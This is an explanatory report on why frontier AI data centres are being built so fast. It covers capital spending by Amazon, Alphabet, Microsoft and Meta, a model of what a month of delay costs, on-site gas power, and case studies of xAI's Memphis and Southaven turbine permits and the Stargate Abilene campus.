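# Why frontier AI infrastructure is being built so fast: state rivalry, capital and speed culture

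## What is being built, by whom and at what cost

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of them, that houses the chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Construction picked up in 2022 and 2023 and has sped up since. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on these sites in 2026, roughly 2 per cent of US GDP. It put worldwide spending by companies and governments at almost $1 trillion. People in the field refer to the chips, data centres and electricity together as compute.

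People usually explain the pace by one of three forces. States, above all the United States and China, want to be ahead of each other in AI. Investors and very profitable parent companies readily supply capital. Some firms have a speed culture, meaning norms that favour more haste than a project's own returns would warrant. A simpler explanation is that customers want more computing than exists and will pay for it, and any account of the other forces has to explain the pace better than that.

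### Inside an AI data centre

An ordinary data centre hosts websites, email, databases and stored files, mostly on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which are good at carrying out varied instructions in sequence. An AI data centre runs on accelerators, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Neural networks consist almost entirely of such multiplications, so a GPU runs them far faster than a CPU, but it also costs far more. The average AI server sold for nine times the price of a traditional one in 2024, according to Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions*, an explainer from the think tank ORF America.

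Technicians stack the servers in steel cabinets called racks, which cost between $1.5 million and $4 million each when full. A leading site can hold up to 10,000 racks, so the contents of a site that size would cost $15 billion to $40 billion. For training, a fast internal network links the chips into what is in effect a single machine, with each chip doing part of the calculation and continually exchanging results with the others. The chips therefore sit close together, which concentrates their demand for electricity. Kuehn and Chawla put the price of a networked cluster of 100,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at more than $5 billion.

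By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is at least two kilowatts per chip, about as much as an electric kettle left on continuously. Nearly all of this energy becomes heat, so the newest sites cool the chips with piped liquid, whereas an ordinary data centre can use cold air. Outside the hall, a site has transformers and either a grid connection or, where the grid cannot supply enough power in time, its own gas turbines. The industry calls this on-site generation behind-the-meter power.

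Chips are the largest expense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research in which IT equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost of a current data centre, and engineering, construction, electrical systems, cooling and generators make up the other 20 per cent. Alphabet's split was less lopsided in the third quarter of 2026, when about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking and 35 per cent on data centres. This may be because it is putting up buildings that it will fill with equipment later.

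Chips and servers are the most expensive part of a data centre and have the shortest life. Operators replace them every three to six years; Alphabet gives its servers a useful life of six years and its data centres seven to forty. Equipment is replaced partly because it wears out, but also because each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity and the rental price of older chips falls. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that the yearly loss of value on IT equipment is about seven times the yearly electricity bill. An owner therefore has to buy most of its compute again every few years just to keep the same amount, and a finished rack loses value while it waits for a grid connection.

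### The builders

Four American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta. They are called hyperscalers because they own data centres on the largest scale. The first three rent much of their capacity to outside customers through their cloud businesses, while Meta builds chiefly for its own products. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 6,000 a day (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press).

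The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, get access to this hardware in different ways. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and uses Google's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on partners. Anthropic's largest cluster with Amazon is at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Amazon (2026) named OpenAI among the customers that had signed new agreements with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud arm, in the months before its third-quarter results. Meta was on the same list, so even a company that spends well over $100 billion a year on its own sites rents additional capacity from a competitor. Adding a lab's announced rental commitments to its cloud provider's construction budget therefore counts many of the same chips twice.

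Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, the best known, are smaller cloud companies that do little except rent out GPUs. In May 2026, CoreWeave offered the lowest on-demand price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find for a GB200 chip, $10.50 an hour, or about $92,000 for a year of continuous use. Hyperscalers can generally charge more because buyers consider them more reliable.

SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is both a lab and a builder. Its Colossus site in Tennessee draws on gas turbines with a capacity of roughly 460 megawatts. SpaceX has also filed plans with the US communications regulator to put data centres in orbit on up to a million satellites. Kuehn and Chawla class this proposal as speculative.

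Chinese companies build on a smaller scale. Alibaba has announced $53 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly plans $23 billion of capital spending in 2026. Amazon spent more than that in an average month of the third quarter. But company budgets understate the Chinese effort, because Beijing is reportedly preparing its own five-year, $295 billion data-centre plan.

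### What they spend

The standard measure of the build-out is capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The table shows capex by calendar quarter, in billions of dollars. It combines Amazon's quarterly releases with analyst Charles Fitzgerald's tally of the four companies' results in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Entries marked "c." are calculated from his totals and growth rates, so they could be off by a billion or two.

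| | Jul–Sep 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Jan–Sep 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36.1 | 54.8 | 78.7 | 179.3 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | c. 24 | c. 45 | 51.4 | 132.0 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | c. 35 | c. 41 | c. 45 | c. 118 | 170 |
| Meta | c. 19 | c. 31 | 34.9 | 85.8 | 135–145 |
| All four | c. 114 | c. 172 | over 210 | over 515 | 720–740 |

For the longer run, Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies together spent about $250 billion in the whole of 2024, not much more than they now spend in a quarter. Amazon's accounts show the climb year by year. Amazon reported purchases of property and equipment of $83.0 billion for 2024 and $131.8 billion for 2025. For the first half of 2026 the figure was already $98.4 billion, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, its second-quarter release. (The table adds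 equipment under finance leases, which makes Amazon's numbers slightly larger.)

Plans have also grown during the year. In January, the four companies' guidance, with an estimate for Microsoft, totaled about $640 billion. To reach even the low end of the October range, they must spend about $205 billion more by the end of December, nearly as much as in the record third quarter. Alphabet alone would need $63 billion to $73 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will likely reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless something deliberately slows the market. This is his extrapolation from hints such as Amazon's "meaningfully more", not a company forecast.

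Capex overstates AI building in some ways and understates it in others. It overstates it because it covers the whole company. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, and AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, or about 65 per cent. It understates it because it leaves out what a company has promised to buy and much of what it will rent. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and a further $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. Meta is taking only a 20 per cent share in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Capex has also outgrown the companies' own cash. In the third quarter Alphabet's was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to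 negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and the company sold bonds and shares.

### Where the capacity is

Engineers describe the size of a site by its power, since electricity limits how many chips it can run. The figures for Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus should not be used to rank the sites, because they measure different things. The 200-odd megawatts at Abilene are the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025. New Carlisle had nearly 500 megawatts of capacity online within eighteen months. The 460 megawatts at Colossus are the generating capacity of its turbines, and its chips may use more or less. All three figures are far above 100 megawatts, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues take as the size of a large data centre, though one too small for training frontier models. The largest sites now planned will draw gigawatts. A typical nuclear power plant produces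 one gigawatt, and a five-gigawatt cluster would use more electricity than London does on average.

The United States has about three-quarters or about two-fifths of world capacity, depending on the measure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count advanced AI computing clusters, and put almost three-quarters of them in the United States in 2025 and 14 per cent in China. The European Union has less than 5 per cent. All the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle. S&P Global, the ratings and data company, counts the power available to IT equipment in data centres of every kind, including those that store photographs and process payroll. On that measure, the United States has 39 per cent and China 22 per cent.

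The American lead is about five to one in advanced AI clusters and less than two to one in powered data-centre space. Much of the difference between these ratios is due to chips, because China could house and power many more than it can get. American export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips to particular countries, keep the best ones from Chinese buyers, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's own output of AI chips in 2025 at 1 to 4 per cent of the American figure.

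Both measures count machines by location, not ownership, so an American company's data centre in India counts as Indian. The count of AI clusters dates from May 2025, before any of the spending in the table above, and the shares may have changed since.

### Drivers, constraints and justifications

Executives, officials and critics give many reasons for this building, but these may not all be causes. A driver is a force whose removal would make building slower or smaller, while a constraint is a limit whose removal would make it faster or larger. Microsoft ran into a constraint in October, when it cut its guidance for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A justification is a reason someone gives for building, which may also be a driver or may have no effect on the pace.

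A force counts as a driver if construction would slow without it, assuming the other forces stayed the same.

Suppose a cloud company announces a 100-megawatt site that a software firm has already contracted to rent in full for five years, and its chief executive says at the ground-breaking that America must stay ahead of China. In the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by S&P Global, President Trump likewise calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Without the rivalry with China, the contract would still pay and the site would open on the same day, so the rivalry is only a justification here. The contract is a driver, because without it the company might still build and hope to find another tenant, but probably later or on a smaller scale. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, customer demand matters more than any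 other factor. A 5 per cent increase in revenue raises the lifetime value of a data centre by about 8.5 per cent, more than twice what a developer gains by choosing the United Arab Emirates, the best location in their ranking, over the United States.

Real projects are rarely this clear-cut. A regulator may have hurried the permit out of fear of China, in which case the company would have built anyway but opened later, and rivalry sped up the project without causing it. Or the tenant may be a lab whose backers invested because they worried about a Chinese lead, in which case the test must cover the tenant's contract as well as the landlord's building.

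The test can also fail when either of two forces would be enough on its own. A company with a signed commercial tenant and a defence ministry eager for the same space would go ahead even if one of them dropped out, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both and then restoring each separately shows that either would have been enough.

No experiment can remove China or the bond market to test its effect, so the usable evidence comes from places and periods in which one force was weak while the others were strong. It also comes from contracts, accounts and internal records that show what a company knew when it committed the money. A chief executive's speech at a ground-breaking is weaker evidence, because the executive would have much the same reason to give it whether or not China had affected the decision.

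## Why a month of delay is so expensive

A data centre earns nothing until its chips have electricity. People in the industry use "time to power" for the time from a project's approval until its chips run. The money an owner loses by opening later is also the most the owner should be willing to pay to open sooner. This potential loss would give builders a reason to hurry even without a Chinese rival or a company culture that especially values speed.

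### The Carnegie model

*The Compute Coalition* estimates the cost of delay in detail. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a hyperscaler that uses its own cash to build a 100-megawatt site from scratch and fill it with GB200 chips. They estimate the time to power and the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The site runs for twelve years, and its owner replaces the chips every four. They add eight times the business's average yearly operating earnings to account for its remaining value at the end.

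At about two kilowatts a chip, 100 megawatts can run roughly 39,000 chips, along with cooling and other equipment. The owner rents out the chips at $10 an hour each, and customers use them 70 per cent of the time, which brings in almost $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. As the chips age, monthly income could drop to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues discount these future sums to their present value at 6 per cent a year after inflation, their estimate of a big technology company's cost of capital. The total for the American site is about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that the owner would lose if a single factor changed.

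| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate server tariffs (20 per cent, of which buyers bear 60 per cent) | 172 |
| Price of on-site turbines doubles (sites that use them) | 168 |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | 61 |
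| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

A year's delay costs about $550 million by the paper's estimate, more than paying double for electricity over the site's whole life. Electricity takes less than 5 per cent of revenue under the model's assumptions, so its price matters little. Cheap land and labour do not help much either, since most of the money goes on chips that cost about the same everywhere.

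### Why the loss is smaller than a year's income

A year's delay would lose the owner $543 million, less than the $2.4 billion or so that the site would take in during a year at full capacity. The loss is smaller because the site still runs for twelve years, only later, and the owner also pays for the chips later. The owner loses the difference in value between money now and the same money a year from now.

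Let V be today's value of all the site's future income minus its costs, and r the yearly discount rate. If everything moves back by t years, the loss is

L = V × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^t]

With V at $10 billion, r at 6 per cent and t at one year, L is $566 million, within 5 per cent of Carnegie's figure. The formula includes only the effect of postponement, which therefore probably accounts for almost all of the loss in the model. By the same formula, a one-month delay costs $48 million, or about $1.6 million a day.

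For a three-month delay, the formula gives $145 million, less than the $178 million in the table. Phillips-Robins and colleagues explain that their model discounts year by year, so a short delay can push a large payment into a different year and make the results jump. This is also why a six-month delay in the table costs well over half as much as a twelve-month one. If the other assumptions hold, the true cost of a three-month delay is probably near these two figures.

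The loss from delay depends heavily on the discount rate. A company whose capital costs 12 per cent instead of 6 would lose almost 11 per cent of its site's value by opening a year late. Cheaper capital lets a company build more, but on this calculation it also reduces the loss from waiting.

### Idle capital and the next model

Delay costs more when the builder has already paid for things it cannot yet use. If a company has spent $1.2 billion on a finished 100-megawatt building and then waits three months for power, the idle building adds about $17 million to the loss, at 6 per cent a year. Chips would add far more, but they usually arrive at the end of construction, so a builder that sees the delay coming can often put off the purchase.

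Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this to become harder as operators commit to chip deliveries further in advance. An owner whose chips sit in a warehouse misses the months when they would have rented for the most, and cannot make up the loss later because newer chips will be on the market. In the worst case, a fully equipped 100-megawatt site without electricity forgoes almost $200 million a month, minus the running costs it saves, which is about four times the cost of postponing the whole project. Builders who borrow also keep paying interest, and Accenture's *The new playbook to energize AI data center development* (2026) warns that a long delay can make them miss financing milestones.

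A frontier lab that gets its chips sooner can also train its next model sooner. A better model attracts customers and revenue, and it can help the lab's researchers build the one after it. Accenture adds that a lab with an early model collects usage data that improves later models, so a delay can permanently reduce the lab's market share. However, Accenture advises companies on such projects, and it does not estimate the size of this loss.

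The $543 million seems to leave out this compounding advantage, because the discounting formula produces the same figure without accounting for rivals. The advantage depends on being faster than other labs. If every lab got its chips three months sooner, all of them would collect income earlier but none would gain on the others. Even a monopolist would have a reason to hurry, because income is worth more the sooner it arrives, but only the compounding advantage gives labs a reason to race each other. That advantage could be worth much more or much less to a lab than the rent is to its landlord.

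### How long builders wait

Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure the time from when a project has its main permits and a plan for power to when its first chips run. This takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. After the first chips run, reaching full capacity takes about another year.

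These differences largely determine how countries rank by the value of a site. The UAE comes first, the United States second and Germany last. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects took nine months less, and would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer. India's cheaper construction does not make up for its longer timelines.

The timelines involve considerable judgement. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues began with 20 sites tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI. Sites that relied mainly on their own power plants took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these numbers to 18 and 30, because grid queues have lengthened and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects, then published the average of the two, 24 months. The UAE figure is based largely on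 one project, Stargate UAE, and leaves out the effects of the war in Iran. In a scenario where a prolonged war delays construction by a year and makes shipping and insurance more expensive, the UAE drops to sixth.

The length of a timeline also depends on when it starts. The data-centre company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a site there, but the India estimate uses a timeline of about three and a half years for Colt's projects there. Because counting starts after the main permits, it also leaves out much of the time that builders lose to local refusals.

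For most operators the slowest step is the grid connection. New American power plants waited an average of five years to connect in 2023, compared with less than two in 2000–2007, and a large transformer now takes more than two years to arrive. Builders make the queues worse by applying in several places at once. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts in mid-2024, and that 68 per cent of them were for land the applicants did not control. The report was written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data to the industry.

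### Paying to open sooner

Getting a 100-megawatt site running three months earlier is worth $145 million to $178 million, based on the formula and the Carnegie table. For a one-gigawatt site, the gain is about $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion if costs and income both grow tenfold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider tenfold growth reasonable for costs, since servers, networking and much of the construction scale with capacity. It is less certain that customers would rent ten times as many chips at the same price.

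Suppose the host town asks for $20 million for a new waterworks and will settle the last permits three months sooner if it gets the money. The builder of the 100-megawatt site would still be at least $125 million better off after paying. It would earn the payment back in the first 13 days saved, and the builder of a gigawatt site would do so in about 30 hours. A $20 million fine for starting work early would not deter the builder either, because a charge changes the decision only if it exceeds the value of the time saved. A court order that stops work for six months is more effective, because the delay itself costs the owner of the smaller site roughly $290 million to $350 million.

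On-site gas power is the main way builders save time. By the Carnegie estimates, an American site that uses it opens a year sooner than one that waits for the grid. Large piston engines and turbines derived from jet engines both cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt installed, according to Pandey and colleagues. Operators must also buy spare machines because they have no grid to fall back on when one fails. In Pandey and colleagues' examples, supplying 200 megawatts reliably takes nine turbines totaling 270 megawatts or 26 engines totaling 286. At those ratios, power for 100 megawatts costs about $230 million to $290 million, roughly half the value of the year saved.

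*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives a later, higher SemiAnalysis estimate of about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment for a complete off-grid plant, or $500 million for 100 megawatts. At that price, a year's head start is worth barely more than the plant costs. The owner also saves on grid electricity in the meantime and can keep the machines as backup instead of buying diesel generators. But the owner has to pay for fuel and maintenance, and on-site power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power. A three-month head start would not justify buying the plant at either price, though renting may still make sense. xAI rented truck-mounted turbines for its first Colossus site.

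The calculation is much more favourable for a lab that sells the output of its models. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who pay per use, at gross margins above 90 per cent, so a lab could pay for the power plant with 20 days of revenue. This overstates the value of time, because it treats income as lost when much of it would only come later, and because gross margin leaves out the cost of developing the models. But a lab that earned a quarter as much could still pay its landlord well for an early opening.

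Builders have accepted drawbacks in their power equipment to save time. The energy company Williams is building two gas plants for Meta in Ohio, one of which combines 30 turbines and engines of four different models, making maintenance harder. Pandey and colleagues infer that Williams put speed first. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes a developer who could not find enough conventional turbines and ordered $1.25 billion worth of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product.

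Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. For 100 megawatts, they cost $100 million to $230 million more than turbines, excluding spares, but they make up the difference if they arrive two to five months earlier. They also emit few of the pollutants that hold up air permits. Oracle switched to fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a site in New Mexico, after permit delays.

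Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about three gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. They count firm orders for about 75 gigawatts more, but warn that many projects may run late. In *US Grid Constraints* (June 2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues forecast that by 2028 more than half of the data centres added each year will use on-site power. Epoch AI argues in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power shortages will probably not hold back American construction dramatically or permanently, because builders have several ways around them.

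Buying gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection saves less time as more companies do it. Jet-derived turbines had waiting times of 18 to 36 months at the end of 2025, and the manufacturer GE Vernova is sold out through 2028. A company that orders a large turbine today may wait as long as it would for a grid connection. Because an earlier place in the queue is an advantage, companies have a reason to order turbines before they are sure they need them.

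### How much depends on rents

Most of the information needed to check these calculations is proprietary. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worked largely from public data and interviews, and they derived their figure of $10 an hour from prices for customers who rent without a long contract. Large customers usually pay less, but hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds, so the researchers treat the figure as a compromise.

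The claim that time matters more than the price of power holds only while rents stay high. A site's value rises about 1.7 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in revenue, so a modest error in the assumed rents would change the result. If the same ratio applies when revenue falls, rents 20 per cent lower would cut the site's value from $10 billion to about $6.6 billion. A year's delay would then cost about $370 million, less than the $441 million loss from doubled electricity prices.

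Falling chip prices could make the cost of delay higher or lower than estimated. A site that opens a year late with the same chips has to sell computing at lower prices, so it loses more than the formula suggests. If it opens with a newer generation instead, it gets more computing from the same electricity, and the owner gains something by waiting. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that each generation earns about as much as the last, because computing per watt rises about as fast as the price of computing falls. They warn that an error of a few percentage points in either trend would change the conclusion considerably.

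*EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025), by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, gives a much lower value. It considers a hyperscaler that expects a 30 per cent return on a site costing $12 million per megawatt, plus $1 million per megawatt a year to keep the equipment current. To open a year sooner, that company would pay up to $450 per kilowatt above a base price of $2,000 for generating capacity. For 100 megawatts, the extra comes to $45 million, about a twelfth of Carnegie's figure. The gap probably arises because $12 million per megawatt covers little more than the building, so the estimate leaves out most of the cost of the chips and the revenue from them.

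Recent rents fit the Carnegie figure better, though they vary widely. Pandey and colleagues put an AI cloud's income at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year at the end of 2025, less than half of Carnegie's opening rate. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* reports prices of up to $50 billion, about twice Carnegie's opening rate, for large blocks of capacity available soon. A builder with a contract at the higher price can justify almost any on-site plant. At the lower price, a company that pays $500 million to open 100 megawatts a year sooner is probably either counting on a lead over its rivals or hurrying more than the returns warrant.

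## Speed as a norm inside the companies

A company has a speed culture only if its norms push people to work faster than the financial returns justify. Managers might, for example, promote whoever finishes first or treat a request for another week as a lack of commitment. Haste alone is not evidence of such a culture, because any builder would hurry if a month's delay on a 100-megawatt site cost it $48 million.

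### A test for speed culture

Suppose a check, such as an inspection, takes d days, and each day of delay costs the company c. If the company skips the check, there is a probability p that it will face a fine or stoppage costing F. A company that simply calculates will skip the check when

c × d > p × F

A company with a speed culture will sometimes skip it even when the left side is smaller.

On the 100-megawatt site, each day of delay costs about $1.6 million, so a two-day inspection costs $3.2 million. Suppose skipping it carries a 5 per cent chance of a court order that stops work for six months, at a cost of $290 million. The expected loss is $14.5 million, so a company weighing only the financial costs would wait for the inspection. At the same odds, it would skip a permit that takes six months, because waiting would cost $290 million. Skipping the inspection is therefore much stronger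 evidence of a speed norm than skipping the permit, which financial calculation alone could explain. Haste is also evidence of such a norm when a project's returns are too low or too uncertain to justify the expense.

Harm to neighbours does not enter this calculation unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. Where enforcement is weak, a company can pollute a neighbourhood to save time even if it has no speed culture.

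The test has some problems. Managers may misjudge p. Beating a rival may make a day worth much more than $1.6 million, and outsiders can't see how much. A norm of haste can also be a sensible shortcut, since a company that always hurries may get several of a hundred decisions wrong and still do better overall than one that deliberates over each.

### Colossus in Memphis

Elon Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought its Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100 chips online, and that the work had taken 122 days from start to finish. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and shares credit for the construction, gives the same number and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Both companies have an interest in making the project look fast. A 122-day build would have started in early May, but Fortune (2024) reported that xAI selected its Memphis site only in June, so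 the count may include some earlier planning.

In *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI says it was told the job would take 24 months and that it "removed whatever was unnecessary". The largest step it removed was constructing a building. According to R&D World, xAI rejected quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction and moved into an abandoned Electrolux factory. It also leased generators and a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity. The 122 days were spent refitting a factory with partly rented equipment, so they are a poor comparison with the 24 months.

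The factory came with only 15 megawatts of power. Colossus later drew an estimated 250 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At that ratio, 15 megawatts would have run about 12,000 of the first 100,000 chips. xAI made up much of the difference with gas turbines at the site. Three weeks before Musk's announcement, The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported that the turbines had no air emissions permit.

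xAI eventually ran as many as 35 turbines. As Wittenberg (2025) reports in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, the company first applied for permits in the winter, six months after it had started the machines, and until then none had equipment to limit smog-forming pollution. The Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. These were to have selective catalytic reduction, a treatment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. xAI removed the other 20. By the end of that summer the permitted turbines and the regional grid were powering the site, according to Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent opponents of the turbines. xAI had therefore put off the permit, the pollution controls and much of its grid supply until after it was training models.

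Whether xAI broke the law in Memphis is disputed. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center replied that no such exemption covers turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. The health department says xAI met all applicable rules.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a new turbine rule in January 2026, but lawyers and reporters read it differently. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that the agency reaffirmed a decades-old policy of requiring permits for such turbines. The law firm Clark Hill says in *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) that the rule greatly reduces permit obligations for some data-centre turbines. The text in the Federal Register (2026) partly supports both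 readings. It sets standards for stationary turbines in temporary use, so they are still regulated, but it exempts certain sources from one kind of operating permit.

Financial incentives are enough to explain why xAI started without a permit. The permit took roughly half a year to get. If xAI had applied at the start of May 2024 and waited, it might have had approval around November, two months after the cluster was ready. By the Carnegie formula, a two-month delay would cost a site of about 125 megawatts some $120 million. Leaving $5 billion of chips idle for those two months would add about $50 million. Since county officials said temporary turbines needed no permit, the risk of a penalty must have looked small.

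xAI's six-month wait to apply for the permit is harder to explain. Applying would have taken some staff time but probably would not have stopped any turbines. A company with a speed culture neglects easy checks like this. But the delay could also be innocent, because the permit covered a permanent plant that xAI may not have designed until the winter.

### Colossus 2 and the Southaven turbines

xAI used the same approach at its next site. It bought a warehouse in Memphis for Colossus 2 in March 2025 and put the power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued in April 2026. Its complaint alleges that xAI installed the turbines between August and December 2025, and that at least 27 of them, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, were on the site by April. By October there were 69, according to HottyToddy's *Judge denies Trump administration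 request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), which also reports a five-month extension for the temporary machines because the permanent ones were late.

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not mobile sources under the state's air-quality plan and let the NAACP's suit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an order against the turbines while the case continues.

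Skipping the permit probably saved less time in Southaven than in Memphis. If xAI had applied in March 2025 and Mississippi had taken half a year, approval would have come around September, while the turbines were still arriving. The permit for a plant this large could well have taken longer, though.

xAI also had more to lose from a shutdown. With some machines kept as spares, 495 megawatts of turbines can reliably supply about 370 megawatts. At the rents in the Carnegie model, computing that uses that much power earns up to $730 million a month, so even a short court-ordered shutdown would be very expensive unless xAI could get power elsewhere.

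Southaven is the best evidence for a speed culture among the construction cases, but it is not conclusive. The regulator's letter made a shutdown look unlikely. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that the Justice Department later asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. A company that expected this kind of help could have gone ahead simply because it judged the risk to be low. It could have repeated what it did in Memphis out of a habit of haste, or because it had learned there that it could run turbines for a year and then get a permit.

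### Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, went up quickly with much less controversy over permits. The developer Crusoe is building it for Oracle, which owns the chips, and OpenAI, which uses them. Crusoe (2025) says that construction began in June 2024 and that the first two buildings were "energized" within a year, but Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* says they were energized in September 2025. Energized means only that a building has electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* says that Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, about a year after land clearing started, and that the first building became fully operational in late September. The second followed in December.

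The site also had a head start, because the energy company Lancium had originally planned a bitcoin farm there and broke ground at the end of 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. A 200-megawatt substation dating from 2022, which its owner expanded in 2024, could power the first two buildings. The first building took about 33 months from Lancium's ground-breaking.

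SemiAnalysis claims that xAI did in six months at Colossus 2 what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months, but the dates used in such comparisons mark different events.

| Site | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | About 2 May 2024, counting back from Musk's figure | Cluster online, about 1 September 2024 | 122 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI buys an existing warehouse, 7 March 2025 | Cooling equipment for about 200 megawatts on site, 22 August 2025 | 168 |
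| Abilene, Building 1 | Land clearing, 31 May 2024 | Building fully operational, about 26 September 2025 | 483 |

xAI started Colossus 2 with an existing warehouse, while Abilene was built on bare land. The build time claimed for Colossus 2 also ends when cooling equipment arrived, and SemiAnalysis could see neither a substation nor turbines in the aerial image from that time. xAI was probably still faster, but by less than the claim suggests.

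Crusoe saved time mainly by building in parallel. When the first building opened, workers were still finishing the second and installing cooling equipment at the third, and they had just completed the roof of the fourth. Five of the ten gas turbines and a much larger substation for the rest of the campus were still under construction. Epoch AI estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026. If Crusoe had waited to open all eight together, the first two would have stood idle for about ten months. By the Carnegie formula, that delay would have cost almost $1 billion.

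Epoch AI's sources include the developer's application for an air permit for the first two buildings at Abilene. Its history of the site shows no sign that the developer skipped a check, though satellite images would not reveal most skipped checks. A company guided only by financial calculation would have built Abilene in much the same way, since a tenant was waiting and so much money was at stake.

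Executives gave two reasons for the haste when the first phase opened. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, spoke of the "velocity required to help America win the AI race", while Oracle's Mahesh Thiagarajan cited "unprecedented demand". Oracle's need for capacity would explain the schedule on its own.

### Meta's $200 billion

Meta's mix of turbines and engines in Ohio is weak evidence of a speed culture, because opening months earlier is worth the extra maintenance. Its decision about how much to spend is more informative, because Meta has fewer outside customers than the cloud companies to guarantee a return.

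Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought the risk was "higher on the other side". According to Windows Central's *Meta is betting big on Superintelligence*, he feared that Meta would be "out of position" if it built too slowly and another company was first to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He admitted that an AI bubble was "quite possible", but said Meta was not at risk of going out of business, unlike labs that depend on investors.

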